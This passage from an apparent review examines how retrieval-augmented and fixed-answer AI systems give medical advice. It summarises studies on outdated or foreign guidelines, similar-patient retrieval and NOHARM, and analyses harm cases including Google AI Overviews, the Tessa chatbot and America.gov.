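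The comparison somewhat favours the excerpts because the researchers also used them to create the cases, so each excerpt contained the item its case was about. In practice, a system would have to choose the excerpt itself, so the result for excerpts that Gemini 3.8 Flash chose (91.3%) is a more realistic guide than 96.2%.

Short excerpts can also leave out important information. One patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, had an abnormal channel near the anus that was leaking fluid. Given the excerpt on tests, the model ordered every scan the guidance required, but the recommended antibiotics appeared only in the treatment section. The model prescribed them when it had the full monograph.

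### Old guidance and foreign guidance

A separate set of 630 cases is based on recent changes to the American monographs. In one, a 57-year-old man has slightly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The new guidance lowers the risk threshold for recommending drugs from 10% to 7.5%, so he should now be offered treatment.

Without documents, the models followed the current guidance in 70.9% of these cases on average. Web search added only 4.6 percentage points. Supplying the updated monograph added 15.0 points, which is strong evidence for the main premise of RAG, that models answer better when given relevant documents. Even with the current text, about 14% of the plans did not follow the guidance, much as models in ChronoEvo often failed to use a revision in full.

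All seven models did worse when given the superseded monograph than when given no documents. A RAG system with an outdated collection can therefore give worse advice than the same model without retrieval. The effect on ordinary questions would be smaller, because the researchers designed every test case to depend on something that had changed.

Another 731 pairs of cases tested differences between countries. In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The American edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for almost everyone her age with diabetes. The International edition follows NICE, which recommends routinely offering statins only when the risk is at least 10%.

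The models were given each patient's country, but they scored 11.1 points higher on the American cases than on the International ones. Their plans for British patients sometimes included British details, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, but applied American criteria. Web search raised the International score by 4.2 points and left the American score almost unchanged. Supplying the monograph for the patient's region raised the International score by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and cut the gap to 5.4 points. Scores on both sets of cases fell sharply when the monograph was for the wrong region.

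These results come from a company testing its own models, with one of those models as the grader. Gemini models also wrote the cases, which could favour plans by similar models. The grader's scores matched the physicians' exactly on 89.0% of 200 plans, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same plans. The physicians had also seen an earlier version of its scores before giving their own. The comparisons between kinds of information are probably more reliable than the absolute scores, since the same grader scored every version.

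Each case in the study supplied the patient's history, examination and test results, so the study did not test how well the models gather missing facts. Each reference answer came from one monograph, so the results provide little evidence about how the models handle patients whose illnesses call for conflicting treatments.

### Searching for similar patients

Another approach is to retrieve records of people who resemble the patient. *DoctorRAG* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines such records with statements from medical textbooks and exam material. The system uses dense retrieval to compare the new question with each stored patient's complaint or conversation, then passes the best matches to the language model, along with those patients' diagnoses, treatments and demographic details.

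Those extra details don't affect the ranking unless they also appear in the complaint. Two people who describe the same pain can therefore be close matches even if only one is pregnant. The language model has to detect the difference after retrieval.

Lu and colleagues tested DoctorRAG on six datasets in Chinese, English and French. The tasks included diagnosing patients, recommending treatment and answering nephrology exam questions. They report that it outperformed other RAG systems. About 80% of the patient records in each dataset went into the retrieval pool and the rest served as test cases, so the test patients came from the same sources as the stored ones. A real clinic's patients might have fewer close matches in the pool.

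*MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses more clinical detail. It ranks stored patients partly by keywords for diagnoses, other illnesses and important treatments, and partly by similarity of meaning. The pool contains 36,000 cases, half from intensive care records and half from a program that simulates patients. The system also searches a network of facts, built from 118 WHO and 525 NICE guidelines, that records relations such as which drugs are unsafe with which conditions.

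The researchers tested whether a language model did better when given information on similar patients and a network of medical guidelines. They used two sets of exam questions and 1,000 intensive care notes, for which the model had to write the treatment plan. On MedQA, one of the exam sets, GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.6% alone, 85.1% with similar patients, 87.0% with the guideline network and 91.2% with both. Adding similar patients raised the MedQA score by 0.5 percentage points when the model had no guidelines and by 4.2 points when it did.

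The scores for the intensive care notes measured how closely each plan matched the original doctor's in wording and meaning. A plan that follows newer guidance could therefore score lower than one that imitates past practice. Chen and colleagues also point out that no standard test exists for whether two patients are similar in the ways that matter.

Even in a large pool of cases, exact matches become scarce as more facts about the patient are considered. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, so 36,000 cases would provide about 35 for each if the facts split the patients evenly. Twenty facts give more than a million combinations, so most have no case at all. A system therefore has to ignore some differences between patients, and which ones it can safely ignore depends on the question.

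### Checking whether stored advice applies

*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit check that old advice applies to a new patient before the system reuses it. The system is designed mainly to protect privacy. A small model inside the hospital handles each case and can consult larger models outside it, but every consultation risks revealing who the patient is. The system therefore saves the outside advice as general lessons. For a later patient, it retrieves the ten most similar lessons. Another language model then picks at most one and confirms in a second step that it applies. If none does, the local model can decide by itself or consult the outside models again.

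This check addresses the main weakness of returning the nearest match, because the system can reject a lesson that is similar but doesn't fit. In a test on 897 emergency department visits by 200 patients, the system sent 15% fewer messages to the outside models with a memory that grew after each visit than with an empty memory, and its accuracy was equal or slightly higher.

However, accuracy was only about 60% in both versions. The tasks were to predict the main diagnosis, whether the patient would go home, and whether the hospital would record a procedure. None of them tested treatment advice, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how often a lesson that didn't apply passed the check. Privacy may also make the check harder. In one example, the local model described an 81-year-old woman to the outside models only as an older adult, but the right dose can depend on a patient's exact age.

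### Registries of conflicting guidelines

Even when a system has found the right patient group in each guideline, it still has to resolve conflicts between the guidelines, which is the fourth step. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) addresses this step for ME/CFS, a long-term illness that causes severe fatigue and often gets worse after exertion. NICE reversed its earlier guideline and now rejects graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity. It also advises against cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy, as a primary treatment. A German institute, IQWiG, interpreted the same trial differently and found short-term benefits from the talking therapy.

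ARCagent searches 1,706 passages from ten sources and uses a hand-written registry of four disputed topics: the exercise programme, the talking therapy, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. If a question contains one of the registry's trigger phrases, the system checks whether the retrieved passages take different positions. If they do, it instructs the language model to give both positions and name their sources. If no phrase matches, the system ranks the disputed passages lower, so the answer to an unusually worded question could leave out the disagreement.

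Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions, all about ME/CFS. A small language model checked each reply for a list of required points:

| System | All questions | Questions about conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 without retrieval | 91.1% | 87.6% |
| ARCagent's simpler retrieval-first version | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| Full ARCagent, with Grok-4.20 | 95.3% | 92.5% |

As in the study by Kim and colleagues, simple retrieval made a strong model slightly worse. The full system's advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because three medical graduate students who didn't know which system wrote each reply scored ARCagent at 93.6% and Grok-4.20 without retrieval at 94.1%.

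Reporting both positions is a poor reply when newer guidance has replaced the old, or when the guidelines apply to different countries, because the patient needs to know which one to follow. A registry could record these distinctions, and ARCagent's registry is a plain text file that a clinician can edit. But someone has to find each conflict first, and Xie and Du's search of diabetes guidelines suggests there are far more than four.

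## Harm from fixed answers in medical consultation

"Three days of nitrofurantoin" is the wrong answer for a woman with a kidney infection, but it may never hurt her. If she mentions her fever to the pharmacist, the pharmacist will probably send her to a doctor. A fixed answer injures someone only when several things go wrong in turn:

- The answer is wrong for this patient.
- It doesn't show the conditions under which it holds.
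- The patient can't tell that it doesn't apply.
- The patient acts on it.
- Nobody catches the mistake in time.

### How likely each step is

Suppose each step has a probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of harm is then the product:

P(harm) = P(wrong) × P(conditions missing) × P(unnoticed) × P(acted on) × P(not caught)

With invented values of 10%, 50%, 80%, 50% and 50% for the five probabilities, the answer harms 1% of the people who receive it. Halving any one of the probabilities halves the harm. A developer who can't make an answer fit more people can still protect some of those it doesn't fit by adding a warning such as "not if you have a fever".

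Nobody seems to have measured all five for a single system. The evidence is best for wrong answers, which researchers can count without following any patients.

Some evidence suggests that systems leave out conditions. BMJ Group reports that the five chatbots in the February 2025 test answered with confidence and few caveats, and refused only 2 of 250 questions. However, the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, so everyday questions might have produced better answers. Caveats are also a poor substitute for conditions, because "Consult a doctor" gives a pregnant reader no reason to suspect that a particular drug is wrong for her.

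It is harder to establish whether patients notice when advice is meant for somebody else. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, point out that fluent, confident prose gives no sign of an error. Readers could find the missing conditions in the original source, but *Correcting False Health Claims and Navigating AI-Generated Information* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes research suggesting that people may be less likely to visit the sources behind AI answers. In the Oxford study, people were also poor at picking out the correct medical conditions from those a chatbot had suggested. This evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers counted how often patients fail to notice.

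Many people act on what they read. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026) cites a survey-based estimate that about 14 million Americans had skipped seeing a healthcare provider because of a chatbot's advice. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes a woman in Texas who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. The survey relies on self-reports, and some of the skipped appointments were presumably unnecessary.

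The chance that somebody catches the mistake depends on the kind of advice. To get a prescription drug, a person has to go through a prescriber and a pharmacist, either of whom may notice a problem. But they can change their diet, buy ibuprofen or decide to stay at home without speaking to anyone.

### Four kinds of harm

| Harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | A sick person concludes that nothing is wrong | A liver result looks normal against a range meant for other people |
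| Contraindicated treatment | A person takes something that is unsafe for them | Someone on warfarin takes ibuprofen |
| Delayed care | A person gets the right care too late | Someone with an emergency waits two days for an appointment |
| Needless alarm | A healthy person believes they are ill | A normal liver result looks high against a range that is too narrow |

False reassurance often causes delay, but people who know they are ill can also delay because they misjudge the urgency. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, a result that Salud America!'s *Is AI a Reliable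 Source for Health Information?* also reports. ChatGPT Health composes its replies and can use a patient's details, so fixed answers are not the only cause of delay.

A single answer can falsely reassure one person and needlessly alarm another. ALT is an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells into the blood. The American College of Gastroenterology's 2017 guideline puts the upper limit of normal at 29 to 33 units per litre for men and 19 to 25 for women, so a result of 28 is normal for a man but high for a woman. A page that gives everyone a limit of 33 would reassure a woman with that result, and a page that gives everyone 25 would worry a man with it. No single limit would be right for both. Many laboratories use higher limits, so the source of the range also matters.

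Good evidence on needless alarm is hard to find because the alarm may lead to an extra appointment and a normal test result, which nobody would report as an injury.

### Why the same people get the wrong answer

Suppose 10,000 people ask a question and the stored answer is wrong only for the 1,000 who are pregnant. Doctors who each gave wrong advice at random 10% of the time would also mislead about 1,000 of the 10,000.

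The doctors are equally likely to be wrong about any patient, so a pregnant woman has a 10% chance of getting wrong advice. If she sees two doctors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. The stored answer is wrong for her every time, and asking again returns the same text. Another website may not help if it copied from the same source. Real doctors' mistakes are less independent, since many learned from the same textbooks, but a second doctor can at least ask a question that the first one forgot.

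Repetition also makes a fixed error easier to find. If each of the 1,000 misled women has a 0.2% chance of reporting the problem, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Correcting a fixed answer once corrects it for everyone who asks later, whereas different errors that each affect one person would have to be reported separately. However, this helps only if the women realise that the answer was wrong and have somewhere to report it.

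### Google's AI Overviews

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries. A short search includes no facts about the patient, so the summaries can fail in the same way as stored answers do.

A search for the normal range of liver blood tests produced "masses of numbers" with little context. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, the AI summary did not account for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Gregory (2026) reports in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that experts called this "dangerous" and "alarming" because people with serious liver disease could conclude that they were healthy.

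Another summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, experts said that patients need the opposite advice and that following the summary could leave them too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Low-fat diets suit some people with other digestive problems, such as gallstones, but it isn't clear where the summary got its advice. Since the search named the disease, this was closer to a plain error than to a failure to consider the patient's circumstances.

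Google described the feature as "helpful" and "reliable". It told the Guardian that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites. That may well be true of the liver ranges, but a range that is accurate for the people a laboratory tested can still mislead a reader of a different age or sex.

Google also said it works to make "broad improvements" when summaries miss context. By 12 January it had removed some of the liver summaries, but only for specific search phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The Guardian found that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced summaries, so the removals protected only people who typed the blocked phrases.

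The coverage relies on experts' warnings about what could happen to patients, so it is good evidence of unsuitable answers but weak evidence that patients were injured.

### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close its staffed helpline and planned to direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. At the end of May the activist Sharon Maxwell, who has had an eating disorder, publicly reported that Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weighing herself regularly. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

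Doctors give much the same advice to people who need to lose weight, but counting calories and frequent weighing can make an eating disorder worse. Tessa could have avoided this mistake without asking a follow-up question, because people were reaching it through an eating-disorder charity.

Tessa's harmful advice probably came from a feature added later, not from the answers that people had written in advance. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft had designed the chatbot as a scripted programme, and in a 2022 trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, it reduced concerns about weight and body shape. NPR reported in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had since added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The scripts were safer because the researchers had written them for one group of users and tested them on that group.

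### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, explains that it is currently a chatbot that bases its answers on those sources, and that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

The next day, Gounder, a physician, reported for CBS News in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She asked 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and found both right and wrong answers. The health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, oversees, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

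A system restricted to official sources can give a wrong answer because the source is wrong or because it doesn't fit the patient. In the earlier notation, a source error is an answer that differs from c(q, p, t) for every patient. An error of fit is an answer that is right for some patients and wrong for others.

The CDC's website has an example of a source error. In November 2025 the agency changed its autism page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although large studies have found no link. A chatbot that repeated this page accurately would mislead everyone who asked, even if it first asked about the patient. The remedy is to correct the page or use a better source.

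Suppose an official page recommends the measles vaccine for adults who have no immunity. This is sound advice for most of them, but doctors don't give the vaccine during pregnancy because it contains a live, weakened virus. Correcting or updating the general advice would not tell a pregnant reader about this exception. The system has to ask whether the reader is pregnant or state the exception in its reply.

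Errors in a source may spread further when they carry an official label. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims when they are attributed to an authoritative source.

The operator of a central service can also change its answers for everyone quickly. America.gov at first contradicted President Trump about the 2020 election but soon stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A health agency with the same control could withdraw a dangerous recommendation within hours, but it could also spread a new error just as fast.

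### NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI advice could hurt patients if a doctor followed it exactly. They based 100 cases on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions on a scale from 1 to 9.

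Recommending an action rated 3 or below counted as an error of *commission*. Failing to recommend one rated 7 or above counted as an error of *omission*. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four retrieval-augmented tools for clinicians. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of them were omissions. The retrieval-augmented tools had the lowest error rates. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system reduced the risk by about a third and the best by more than nine-tenths.

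The high share of omissions matters for fixed answers because a missing warning is hard to notice. Wu and colleagues write that an incomplete answer that people trust "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". But the automatic grader often scored an action as omitted when the reply only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The harms are also only potential, since no patient received the advice.

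Wu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should not affect the advice. All the models did worse on the variants, though the drop was smaller for the retrieval-augmented tools. A fixed answer would do well on this test because it ignores the patient's details. It would fail a test in which one new detail should change the advice, but the benchmark has no such variants.

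In a separate experiment, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans. But when they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case on average, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. Plans that included all of those recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's. These results give reason to doubt that a doctor's review will reliably add what an answer is missing, but they don't measure how often a doctor would catch dangerous advice.

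### Harm without a record

DeVerna and colleagues begin with a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was later hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had consulted ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they never recovered the conversation.

The doctors couldn't tell whether the reply to the man had included a caveat that he overlooked. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but not in food. When the doctors put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

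Ordinary medical care leaves more evidence than chatbot advice does. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, and a harmful drug can be reported to a regulator. DeVerna and colleagues argue that only the company that runs a chatbot can see its conversations. Someone the chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect its reply with a late diagnosis months later. People with little access to care are even less likely to appear in follow-up studies.

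Some cases do become public, often through the press. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, draws on news coverage of the Guardian's findings. A database that depends on journalists will overrepresent well-known products and striking mistakes.

The argument explains how injuries could be common without anyone noticing, but not whether they are. Missing records are consistent with very little harm or a great deal, so a low number of reported cases should not reassure anyone.

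DeVerna and colleagues propose that patients should have a right to their own health conversations, that companies should report harmful exchanges, and that independent researchers should have access to the systems. Some of this would be easier for systems that return stored answers. The operator could record the question, the date and the identifier of the answer, and reconstruct exactly what the patient read. If the answer proved dangerous, the operator could also find everyone else who had received it. These records would contain sensitive health data, so access to them would need strict limits.

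### What the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not regulate software as a medical device if it only gives patients general information, such as a textbook page or an explanation of diabetes. Software that analyses a patient's data and recommends a diagnosis or treatment for that patient usually counts as a device. Some software for clinicians is exempt if the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation, but this exemption does not cover software for patients. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to clinicians' software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is appropriate.

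A page that gives everyone the same dose of ibuprofen is general information, while a program that asks whether the user takes warfarin and then advises for or against ibuprofen looks more like a medical device. The intended use also matters, so a company can affect its product's status by how it describes the product. Treating personal advice differently makes sense, because people have more reason to rely on advice that claims to be about them. But it may discourage companies from including useful safety questions, such as the one about warfarin.

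### When the alternative is no advice

Some people who receive a fixed answer would otherwise have received no advice. In a March poll, KFF (2026) found that the cost of care and difficulty getting it led many people, particularly younger users, to ask AI about their health. By June, 29% of US adults were using chatbots for health information at least once a month, and people on lower incomes cited these barriers more often (KFF, 2026). DeVerna and colleagues worry about the harm but acknowledge that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of advice for some people.

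However, a fixed answer can be worse than no answer. In the ibuprofen example, telling everyone "yes" did more harm than good, while recommending paracetamol to everyone was clearly useful. People who don't get an answer may also turn to other sources. In the Oxford study, people who used search engines and other familiar sources chose the right course of action about as often as those who used chatbots.

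The Google Research study gives a more favourable picture of current models than NOHARM. Bergamaschi and colleagues defined a major deviation as a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition. Major deviations appeared in 0.18% to 0.87% of plans across all seven models and every way of supplying information. At that rate, a million plans would still contain 1,800 to 8,700 major deviations.

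The two studies measured errors differently. NOHARM checked each plan against about 40 possible actions and counted a severe error if any important one was missing. Bergamaschi and colleagues checked each plan against criteria from a single reference article and classed significant omissions without an immediate risk of severe harm as moderate. The lower figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a plan omits something important.

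The researchers also compared physicians' plans with and without a model's help. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases, one physician per case, with access to ordinary references but not AI. They then saw a plan from a Gemini model and could revise their own. The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Revision moved 25.5% of the plans to a better grade and 3.0% to a worse one. Major deviations fell from four plans (2.0%) to two (1.0%), which could easily be chance.

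The 50.5% figure probably understates the physicians' ability. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, and busy doctors tend to write short notes that omit routine steps. On specialist cases, the share doubled with AI, from 30.2% to 60.4%. Some of the overall gain may have come from a second chance to think, because every physician wrote the unaided plan first and no comparison group revised without AI.

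The physicians could reject a recommendation that didn't suit the patient, which someone reading the same advice at home often can't do. The study therefore supports giving such tools to doctors more strongly than it supports giving fixed answers directly to patients.
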